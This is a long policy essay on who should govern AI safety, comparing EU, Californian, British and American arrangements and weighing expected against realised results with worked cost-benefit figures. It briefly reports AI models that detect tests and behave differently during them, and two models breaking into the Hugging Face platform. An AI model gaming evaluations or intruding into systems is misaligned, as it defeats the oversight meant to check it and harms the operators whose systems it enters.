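Hardly anyone objects to stopping criminals from shutting down hospitals, so public preferences on that look settled, but they are much less settled on how fast AI should develop. Tucker's slides contrast environmental policy with financial stability on this point, presumably because voters still argue about how much environmental protection they want. A board that checked models for specific cyberattacks could pass the test of settled preferences, but one that set the general pace of AI development would be deciding a question that voters still dispute.

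AI safety plausibly has a commitment problem too. A government may promise to hold back dangerous models, but once a developer finishes one, the benefits of release are immediate, the developer's lobbyists are pressing for it, and an attack using the model may never happen. Developers who expect the government to give in have less reason to pay for safeguards. An independent board could keep the promise more easily, though the mechanism is more speculative than in monetary policy, where expected inflation feeds directly into wage claims. Politicians can also err in the other direction and ban a fairly harmless model after a frightening incident. And a board can help politicians avoid responsibility, as Tucker warns central banks can do when they stand in for governments "tempted to pass the buck".

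Outsiders can judge the Bank of England by the monthly inflation figure, but they can't judge an AI board the same way, because no statistical office publishes the number of attacks that a delay prevented. Congress could give the board goals that outsiders can check, such as testing every model above a certain capability and publishing the results within a month. But a board might meet these goals without preventing any attacks. So even a well-designed AI board would have to rely more on the terms of its delegation than the Bank of England does.

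Medicine may offer a fairer comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't count the deaths it prevents each month either, but outsiders can see much of what it does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates several systems for governing AI and gives the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices the top mark for accountability. Manufacturers submit evidence before a device goes on sale, public committees discuss it, a database collects reports of harm, and the agency can order recalls. The rating is one analyst's judgement, and Rost also warns that disclosure helps less with the most advanced models, some of which detect tests and behave differently during them.

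### Four arrangements in December 2026

Most governments have not built anything like the imagined board. Two of the arrangements in the table rest on legislation and two on executive decisions, and none has a published target for the harm it should prevent.

| Arrangement | Who set the goal | Who wrote the standard | What is binding | Who can reverse it | What result it must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
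| EU AI Act and code of practice | European Parliament and Council | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | The Act; the code is voluntary | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Developers assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's expert report and SB 53 | State legislature and governor | Each large developer, for its own models | Publishing a safety plan, following it and reporting incidents | State legislature; Congress | Published plans and incident reports |
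| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | The institute's staff | Nothing | Ministers | None set by law |
| US CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026 | Commerce secretary and president | CAISI and industry for voluntary standards; the NSA for a secret cyber threshold | Nothing, on paper | Commerce secretary, president or Congress | None published |

### The European Union

The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers adopted the AI Act in 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. The Act states this duty in broad terms, and the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. The code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those who refuse, as Meta did, have to show it in some other way. The people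 who drafted it therefore have considerable influence over what a binding law requires in practice.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. It can also order a developer to take a model off the market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines go up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. But the office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

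Of the four arrangements, this one comes closest to full delegation. A law states the purpose and the means, EU courts can review the fines, and elected politicians can change the terms. They did so in June 2026, when the Council gave final approval to a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Reversing the delegation is harder than in a national parliament, because only the Commission can propose EU laws, but much easier than changing the ECB's treaty. The AI Office is also less independent than a central bank because it belongs to the Commission, whose members are politicians. This makes it easier to control but perhaps less able to keep an unpopular promise.

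### California

In California, elected politicians set AI safety policy after taking advice from experts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system and outside assessments. The legislature put much of this into SB 53, which is less strict than SB 1047 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. SB 53 does not require outside audits, and anyone who objects to that choice can identify the politicians responsible.

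Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must follow the plan and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't set a required level of safety for models. A company's own specialists largely decide that when they write the plan, so the legislature has in effect left the most technical standard to the companies it regulates. Voters can check whether a company keeps its commitments, but a company can make them easier to keep by committing to less.

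Congress could override the state. In June 2026 a bipartisan House proposal would have allowed the federal government to displace state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The Justice Department has also opposed state rules in court, joining a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An act of Congress overriding SB 53 would fit Scharpf's account of democratic control, but a national majority would be reversing a policy that Californians chose.

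### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. Ministers created it inside a government department in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 they renamed it and shifted its focus further towards crime and national security, without needing a vote in Parliament.

The institute needs much less authority than the AI Office because it can only advise ministers and, with developers' consent, test models. A minister who acts on its advice remains answerable for the decision, which is the arrangement Tucker prefers unless there is a commitment problem. If AI safety does have one, Britain is suffering the harm he describes from leaving a task suited to delegation under political control. The House of Commons committee that listed the institute's missing powers in November 2026 was in effect asking for some of the steps of delegation that Britain had skipped. A statutory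 right to test models would give the institute a firmer basis, but it would also give the institute more power that needs to be justified.

### The United States

The American arrangement is the hardest to describe because its practice differs from its official terms. President Trump also signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI, the centre that reviewed GPT-5.6, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

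Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set the centre's original goals when his department announced it, saying it would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists tasks that include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and securing American dominance of international standards. The centre could succeed at promoting the industry while failing to make it safer, and because its goals have no order of priority, Congress would struggle to say whether it was doing its job.

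CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The executive order behind the government's review of new models, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), doesn't mention CAISI. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the agencies only have to consult NIST when they design the process. Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

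So that part of the order could not have given anyone the power to hold back GPT-5.6. This supports Trahan's complaint about the missing law and makes the gap between written policy and practice harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, and suggests that Congress consider what this means for the voluntary approach. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a request.

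The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the secret threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Choosing which hospitals and companies get a powerful model first is partly a decision about distribution, and on Tucker's tests unelected officials shouldn't make large decisions of that kind alone. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for partners. These changes would fix the review process, but it would still have no basis in legislation.

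Control over the centre has become more political. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress its findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it influence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. An elected president is entitled to direct his officials, but voters can hardly tell whether he has directed them well because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

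A president can reverse an arrangement like this with a signature. Trump rescinded the previous administration's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a later president could do the same to his. Congress could make the centre harder to undo by establishing it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill to do this and authorise the centre's funding on 25 June 2026, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. Such a law would provide the elected mandate that an informal arrangement lacks, though it would still need a clear goal to pass Tucker's tests.

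### Technocratic drift in Europe

The EU regulates AI by statute, yet it still faces the charge that experts run its AI policy. In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) sees a "technocratic drift" in which specialists, industry groups and political insiders shape the rules while the people most affected have little say. He argues that ordinary citizens and non-profit groups could hardly use the official consultations, and that lobby groups such as DigitalEurope influenced the wording. To show what is at stake, he mainly cites the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm that wrongly flagged families for childcare benefit fraud. One single mother received a demand for €30,000 and had to rely on food banks.

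The example shows why such people should be heard, but not that European experts ignored them, because a national tax authority under an elected government used that algorithm before the AI Act existed. Alrawi also combines two complaints that call for different remedies. If lobbyists have too much influence, shielding independent experts from them might help, as Steffek would argue, but more shielding would make things worse if the experts themselves are the problem.

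Defenders of the EU can reply that elected politicians made the basic choices and still control them. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The AI Omnibus then postponed some of the Act's rules and added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Politicians have also pressed the experts to do more. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Anyone can now send the office a complaint about a suspected violation within its remit.

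Parliament's control over the law is a good answer to the claim that nobody elected is in charge, but a weaker one to Alrawi's worry about who gets heard. The Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and the high-risk category includes systems that decide who receives public benefits. Parliament's control has therefore so far done little for people in the Dutch mother's position.

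Alrawi would require member states to hold citizens' assemblies or similar forums before adopting national AI plans, and would have an independent observatory study how AI affects people in different regions. Such forums could probably contribute more to rules on benefits than to tests for cyberattacks. But even the code for advanced models involves deciding how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a purely technical question. Developers propose the answer for their own models, and the AI Office reviews it. A citizens' assembly couldn't check whether a model can break into a browser, but it could discuss how long hospitals should wait for a useful tool in order to reduce the risk of such an attack.

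## Expected results or realized results as the justification

Defenders of expert AI policy hold that experts reduce the harm AI could cause, which can mean three different things. Defenders of the limit on GPT-5.6, for example, might mean that it was a good bet on 26 June, given what anyone could know then. This is a claim about expected results, the average of a policy's possible effects, weighted by their probability when the decision is made. They might mean that the limit stopped an attack. This is a claim about realized results, the difference the policy made compared with what would have happened without it. Or they might say little about this limit and mean that a body like CAISI, reviewing one model after another, does more good than harm over the years. This is a claim about an institution's tendency to produce good results.

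One of these claims can be true while the others are false. A decision with good expected results can turn out badly, a reckless decision can turn out well, and an agency that usually decides well can still make a foolish decision.

### Ten restricted models

Suppose a body restricts ten AI models, each of which would otherwise have had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Assume that a restriction removes the danger completely and that the ten chances are independent. The body most likely averted nothing, because the chance that none of the ten would have caused a disaster is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The chance that exactly one would have done so is just under 32 per cent, and the chance of two or more is just under 9 per cent.

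It may still have been right to act. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each restriction costs $20 million in lost sales and delayed uses, and that a disaster would cost $1 billion. Each restriction then prevents $50 million of expected damage, and the ten together have an expected net benefit of $300 million. Yet the most likely result is that they avert no disaster and lose $200 million. The average is positive only because the body sometimes averts a disaster, which brings a net benefit of at least $800 million.

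Luck evens out over a longer series, but slowly. The body would have to restrict 14 such models before it had probably averted at least one disaster, and 45 before the chance of this reached 90 per cent. Both figures depend on the models' risks being independent. If all ten models shared a flaw, so that either all or none of them would have caused a disaster, the body would still avert half a disaster on average, but the chance that it had averted nothing would rise to 95 per cent. Models trained in similar ways may well share flaws, so a real series probably falls between these two cases.

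### Results that come too late

If only realized results could justify the restrictions, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the body had no right to impose any of them. Another body with the same information could have followed the same rule and restricted equally dangerous models. Its restrictions would have been legitimate if one of those models had happened to be the bad one. It seems odd that the right to restrict a model should depend on luck.

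Timing is also a problem, because a developer has to decide whether to comply when the order arrives. Scharpf wants legitimacy to give people a reason to comply with policies they dislike, and a reason that becomes available two years later can't do that. Fabienne Peter makes a related point about legitimacy in general. As Brinkmann presents her argument, legitimacy's main function is to settle how people should act (its "settling function"), which it can do only if they can find out whether a decision is legitimate.

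Brinkmann replies that legitimacy also serves to criticise the powerful. He compares it to university grades, which express the merit of a student's work but also help the student learn, and these two purposes can conflict. Realized results suit the critical purpose much better than the settling one. If a government's restrictions turned out to have averted nothing in twenty years, the companies that paid for them would have good grounds to complain, even if they had been right to comply with each one at the time.

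The table applies the same invented figures to a single model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Restricting the model is the good decision because it costs less than the expected damage.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision:** restrict the model | The model would have caused a disaster. The restriction costs $20 million and averts $1 billion in damage. (5% chance) | The model would have been harmless. The restriction costs $20 million and averts nothing. (95% chance) |
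| **Bad decision:** release the model | The model is harmless, and nobody loses anything. (95% chance) | The model causes a disaster that costs $1 billion. (5% chance) |

Someone who knew all the facts afterwards and judged only by them would call the restriction a mistake 95 times out of 100, and would approve of the release just as often. But releasing such a model costs $30 million more on average than restricting it. Officials who expected the public to judge them this way would have a strong incentive to release every model of this kind.

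### Experiments on outcome bias

People judge decisions partly by how they turn out, even when they know what the odds were. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on it in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 University of Pennsylvania students rated 15 medical decisions, which differed in who had made them and whether the treatment had worked. The students rated decisions higher when they turned out well, although they also said that outcomes should not affect their judgement. The size of the effect was very uncertain because there were so few participants. Every student also saw both the successes and the failures, and some said they had repeated an earlier rating.

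Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version of one case. In the case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. In some versions the man decides to go ahead, and in others his physician does. The operation then succeeds or fails. Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct.

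The operation is a good bet on these numbers. Even if only the survivors gain the five extra years, a patient gains nearly four on average, as well as relief from pain. The participants knew the odds, which were the same in every version. But their average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

People rated physicians and patients about equally after a success (1.81 and 1.76), but ratings dropped further for physicians after a failure (to 0.45, compared with 0.90 for patients). One medical case can't show that the same holds in AI policy. If it does, experts who decide for others will get more blame for a bad outcome than people who take the same risk for themselves.

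Only 44 participants said that the outcome probably or definitely should not count, and they showed the bias too, with averages of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Most of the others thought it should count, and the average answer to this question was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 in every version. At least when asked, most participants seem to have held that results are part of what makes a decision good, so they weren't breaking a rule they believed in when they let the outcome affect their ratings.

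Judging a decision by its outcome may sometimes be reasonable, though it hardly was in this case. Outcomes are evidence about a decision when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew. If an agency cleared a model as safe and the model then shut down a dozen hospitals, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the agency had tested it badly. But the participants already knew that 8 per cent of patients die, so they could learn almost nothing more from one failed operation about whether operating was sensible. People usually dispute the odds in AI policy, so paying some attention to outcomes is less of an error there.

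The experiment had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. It is also the only replication of the 1988 study listed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. But Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence from outside medicine. Basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gave them little information. In another study, people's trust in financial agents depended on the results of the agents' risky investments, although chance alone determined those results.

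According to Aiyer and colleagues, earlier research found that the bias weakened when people had to think about a decision-maker's intentions before judging the decision. When an AI agency restricts a model, it could therefore publish its estimate of the danger and its reasons, so that critics can judge the decision by something other than its outcome.

### Whose probabilities

Expected results can be calculated when the order arrives, and luck doesn't affect them. But they depend on probabilities, which people disagree about. With the figures above, restricting a model is worthwhile if its chance of causing a disaster is above 2 per cent. Suppose the agency's staff put the chance at 5 per cent and the developer puts it at 1 per cent. The restriction then has an expected net benefit of $30 million on the staff's estimate and an expected net loss of $10 million on the developer's. Real forecasts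 of AI catastrophe can differ by much more than these two estimates.

It makes more sense to calculate expected results from the probabilities that the available evidence supports than from those the agency sincerely believes. If sincere belief were enough, a sufficiently frightened agency could justify almost any restriction. But the agency's staff and the developer may read the same test results and still disagree about which probabilities they support. Somebody has to settle the disagreement, and if the agency does, it is asking the developer to accept a justification that rests on the very judgement the developer disputes.

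Brinkmann describes a dispute between perspectivists, who think that what people ought to do depends on their beliefs, knowledge or evidence, and objectivists, who deny this. If an agency had good evidence that a harmless model was dangerous, a perspectivist could say that the agency was right to restrict it. An objectivist could say that the agency should have released the model, though nobody could blame the agency for the mistake. Brinkmann argues that a government can be illegitimate even though some people of ordinary ability have no way of finding out, and he takes this to support objectivism. An expert body that relies on his theory therefore can't assume that good evidence is enough.

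Expected results could even justify a body that never succeeds. If the body's 5 per cent estimate were correct, 45 restrictions would still have a 10 per cent chance of averting nothing, through bad luck alone. It would be worse if the body sincerely believed the figure was 5 per cent when it was really 0.1 per cent. The 45 restrictions would then cost $900 million and prevent only $45 million of expected damage, yet each would look justified on the body's own numbers. Finding the error would require checking how accurate the body's forecasts generally are, which means assessing the institution rather than any single restriction.

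### What Scharpf, Arneson and Brinkmann mean by results

Scharpf's definition of output legitimacy is about institutions in this sense. People trust arrangements they think will produce "generally" effective policies, so a hospital that accepts a limit on a new model relies on the arrangement behind it, without having to check each limit itself. But Scharpf is describing what people believe, and they might trust an agency that has no tendency to solve problems. Output legitimacy can give the agency a real right to be obeyed only if the agency does tend to solve them.

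Arneson also looks at the record rather than at one decision. He writes in *Debate* that democracy's "operation over time produces better consequences" than any feasible alternative, so he seems to mean realized results that add up over a long period. He leaves unclear whether a well-designed democracy would lose its legitimacy after a long run of bad luck. That question matters less for a country that makes thousands of decisions than for a body that restricts ten models. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, argues more directly that a political system is justified by its tendency to make good decisions.

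Brinkmann, too, applies legitimacy to "institutional schemes of exercising power", meaning organised ways of using power systematically over time. His examples include a county's police force, a local liquor board and a country's housing policy. The American system for reviewing AI models would count as such a scheme, but the thirteen-day limit on GPT-5.6 was only one of its actions. Brinkmann adds that generally legitimate institutions may sometimes act illegitimately.

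In his doctoral thesis, *A rationalist theory of legitimacy* (2017), Brinkmann admits that basing legitimacy on justice looks very radical at first sight, but he replies that people should often pursue justice indirectly, using methods that focus on legal validity or democratic procedure. His theory therefore doesn't necessarily require officials to do whatever best promotes justice in each case, regardless of the law, though it might seem to. His 2024 book has a chapter on this idea, indirect instrumentalism.

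Suppose an official in the EU's AI Office is convinced that a developer deserves a larger fine than the law allows. Officials who keep to legal limits may well promote justice better over many cases than officials who follow their convictions, since some of those convictions will be wrong. If so, the official should keep to the limit. The rule is justified by its good results, and the decision is justified by the rule, even in a case where breaking it would have done more good. The official may find that hard to accept when the larger fine would clearly be better. But if officials could drop the rule whenever they felt sure, it would do little to protect people from officials who are sure but wrong.

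The philosophy dissertation *An Act-Focused Theory Of Political Legitimacy* (2018) starts instead from the particular actions of officials, and criticises existing theories for neglecting these and concentrating on the state. It holds that good consequences make such actions legitimate, but it doesn't require officials to work out the consequences of everything they do. They should mostly act on reasons that belong to their roles, and an action is legitimate unless moral reasons from outside the role outweigh those reasons. So a government tester would normally test the model properly without calculating the test's consequences for the country. In practice this is fairly close to Brinkmann's indirect approach.

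### A tendency without a track record

If legitimacy depends on the results an institution tends to produce, its restriction on a harmless model can still be legitimate. *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism* (Monaghan, 2022) describes the view that a sufficiently reliable procedure makes all its decisions legitimate, including the mistaken ones. In Estlund's example, a jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong. A reliable body that restricted ten harmless models through bad luck could defend itself in the same way.

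Estlund requires only that the procedure do better than chance. Monaghan objects that a weighted coin that gave the right verdict 50.01 per cent of the time would meet this standard, but nobody would accept it as a criminal court. He concludes that a procedure's mistakes are legitimate only if the procedure is highly reliable.

This creates a difficulty for any body that deals with rare disasters. If a restriction is correct only when the model would have caused a disaster, a body that restricts models with a 5 per cent chance of disaster is wrong 95 per cent of the time. It would do worse than a coin toss and fail Monaghan's standard badly, even though it might be doing its job perfectly. A fair standard has to count a restriction as correct when the danger was large enough to outweigh the restriction's disadvantages, whatever would have happened later. The body's reliability then depends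 on how well it estimates probabilities, which outsiders can't judge from the number of disasters.

A new body has no record, and a few quiet years provide little evidence that it works, because disasters would have been rare without it. Its defenders can point to its design instead. Bennett recommends political systems that promote the knowledge and moral motivation of decision-makers. For an AI board, one could ask whether its staff know how to test a model, and whether they would gain anything by exaggerating or understating the danger. Someone who disagrees with the board about a particular model might still agree that competent and disinterested people tend to decide better. But until the board has a record, the claim that it tends to decide well is another expected result, and people can dispute the probabilities behind it too.

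Defenders could also borrow a record from elsewhere, such as from a regulator of medicines or the board's own work on a different danger, but it is hard to say which record is relevant. Monaghan considers a similar problem in criminal justice, where courts may treat Black defendants worse than white ones. Someone could say that there are two procedures, only one of which is reliable. But if every difference in reliability made a new procedure, each trial would be its own procedure, always right or always wrong, and reliability would no longer be a tendency across cases. At the other extreme, a board that could define its task as broadly as it liked could count a hundred easy decisions about chatbots as evidence that it can judge biological weapons.

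Monaghan answers that a good overall record doesn't justify authority in cases where people could have predicted failure. A Mercator map is reliable for comparing the size of Germany with that of Belgium, but it makes Greenland look about as large as Africa. Similarly, a board might test most models well and still be unable to judge a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Its success with other models would then give it no authority over that one.

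He adds that it matters who bears the failures. A court could be right 90 per cent of the time and still have no claim on the obedience of a minority that suffered nearly all of its errors. In the same way, an AI board's needless delays might fall almost entirely on small hospitals, because large companies get early access as trusted partners. The board couldn't justify those delays to the hospitals by citing its good average record.

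### Better than what

Defenders have to compare either kind of results with something. Scharpf offers a test for agreements between governments. Suppose that French voters want new AI models held back for ten days, German voters want thirty, and their ministers agree on twenty. Neither group gets what it asked for, but the ministers could never have reached an agreement if it had to match what voters wanted beforehand. Scharpf therefore argues that reasonable voters can ask only that the outcome serve their interests better than "the hypothetical state of affairs" without an agreement. French voters should compare the twenty days with what would happen if each country acted alone. A developer might then release its model in the country with the shorter delay, and criminals there could use it against hospitals in both.

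A policy can pass this test without making things better than they were before. If cyberattacks double after the agreement but would have tripled without it, the policy passes as far as attacks are concerned. It fails if attacks fall by half but would have fallen further anyway because hospitals were already repairing their software. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so even a policy's realized results are partly estimates.

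The test is also rather lenient. In the earlier invented example, the experts' limit on GPT-5.6 had a net benefit of $5 million, and a shorter delay from Congress would have had one of $12 million. The experts' limit would pass if compared with no limit, but it fails Arneson's standard because the shorter delay was a feasible alternative. Scharpf designed his test for negotiations in which the alternative is no agreement. To show that experts should decide instead of politicians, defenders need the stricter comparison with what the politicians would have done.

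Scharpf adds that, strictly speaking, the legitimacy of an agreement covers only what the governments originally agreed to, not how the European Commission and the courts interpret it afterwards. He is writing about the EU's treaties, but much the same could apply to the AI Act. Even if the Act is better than having no common rules, that doesn't automatically justify every interpretation the Commission later gives it. A developer that has to reorganise its risk management to satisfy a new interpretation could fairly ask what would have gone wrong under the old one.

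## Estimating the harm a policy would avert

Officials who restrict an AI model have to estimate the harm they are averting before anyone can observe it. They need four quantities: the chance of a catastrophe without the policy (p), the fraction of that chance the policy removes (f), the loss the catastrophe would cause (L) and the cost of the policy (C). Then:

net expected benefit = p × f × L − C

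The example of the ten restricted models assumed that a restriction removes the danger completely, so f was 1. Defenders of a real policy can rarely assume that, and they usually know even less about f than about p.

### A $100 billion policy against extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together experts on possible global disasters and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants estimated the chances of such disasters and could earn money by persuading one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the median AI expert put the chance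 of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. These figures are dated, since the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they are convenient for illustrating the formula.

Suppose the US government is considering a $100 billion policy to prevent extinction by AI. It counts only the 335 million people in the United States, values each life at $10 million, and doesn't discount future benefits. L is then $3,350 trillion.

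| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without the policy (p) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Expected loss without the policy (p × L) | $100.5 trillion | $12.7 trillion |
| Fraction the policy must remove to break even (f) | about 0.1% | about 0.8% |
| Chance of extinction with a policy that breaks even | 2.997% | 0.377% |

In both columns, a policy that costs $100 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or about one chance in 33,500. At $10 million per life, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 lives, which is also the expected number saved by one chance in 33,500 of saving 335 million people. The experts and the superforecasters could therefore both support the policy if they agreed that it would lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.003 percentage points. They would disagree about a policy that removed 0.5% of whatever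 risk there is, because it would prevent about $500 billion of expected loss on the experts' estimate but only $64 billion on the superforecasters'.

The thresholds are low mainly because L is so large. It is more than a hundred times what the US economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and it is debatable whether it still applies when everyone would die. Counting foreigners or future generations would lower the thresholds further. Discounting would raise them. If the catastrophe were fifty years away and the government discounted at 3 per cent a year, the experts' threshold would rise from 0.1 per cent to a little over 0.4 per cent.

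### How much of the danger a policy removes

Nobody has measured f for any policy against extinction, so defenders of a $100 billion policy cannot take even 0.8 per cent for granted, small as it may seem. A policy can also make things worse. If a government held back the best American models, developers with weaker safeguards might get ahead, and people who defend networks would have to work with poorer tools. Suppose the policy raised the experts' 3 per cent by a thousandth, to 3.003 per cent. Then f would be −0.1 per cent, and the expected loss would be about $200 billion, half from the cost of the policy and half from the added danger. If officials thought the policy equally likely to remove 0.2 per cent of the danger or to add 0.2 per cent, they would be spending $100 billion for no expected reduction in danger.

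The closest thing to evidence about f is expert estimates of risk with and without a policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports such estimates from 272 experts, collected in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent if governments and companies carried on as before and 12 per cent if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, which implies an f of about 44 per cent. For races between developers or states, the estimate fell from 16.6 to about 7 per cent, which implies an f of nearly 60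 per cent.

These fractions are hundreds of times larger than the experts' break-even threshold, but they are little help in estimating what any particular policy would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the efforts brief and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of measures. A single law could account for only part of the reduction. The fractions also summarise what the experts believe, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and nobody has checked such beliefs against real policies.

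The study's definition of a catastrophe also allows a wide range of values for L. If the catastrophe cost $100 billion and killed nobody, lowering its chance by 9.5 percentage points would be worth $9.5 billion. If it killed a million people, with each life valued at $10 million, the same reduction would be worth $950 billion. A $100 billion policy would be worth its cost only in the second case, but the experts' answers are consistent with both.

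Forecasts about specific measures are more useful. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level when they assumed safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. So they expected the two measures together to remove almost four fifths of the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction would justify spending up to about $12 billion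 a year on the measures. The estimate is still a judgement, but critics can question specific assumptions behind it, such as how screening would stop someone who makes the DNA at home.

### Newer estimates of the danger

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12 per cent in 2022 for a catastrophe of this size. The newer forecasts are no higher, but they come from different people answering a different question.

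L is smaller here than for extinction, so the thresholds change. If a tenth of Americans died, the loss would be $335 trillion, and the $100 billion policy would break even at an f of 0.3 per cent with rapid progress and 1.5 per cent with slow progress.

The experts' forecast is 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one, but the two scenarios may differ in more than the speed of AI. A policy that slowed AI down would therefore not necessarily remove four fifths of the danger. For example, a law that slowed down only careful companies wouldn't turn the rapid scenario into the slow one.

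The panel's reasoning also shows how hard it is to define p, since nobody knows quite how much safety there would be without any policy. Some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Their estimates already include some future policy, so a government that used them as the chance "without the policy" would understate the danger. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the related problem that companies try to make their systems controllable even without a policy, because customers want systems that do as they are told.

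Other recent estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. Their mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high estimates, so a government that used the mean would calculate about three times the benefit it would using the median. The Harvard audience's mean before the event was 50.5 per cent, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

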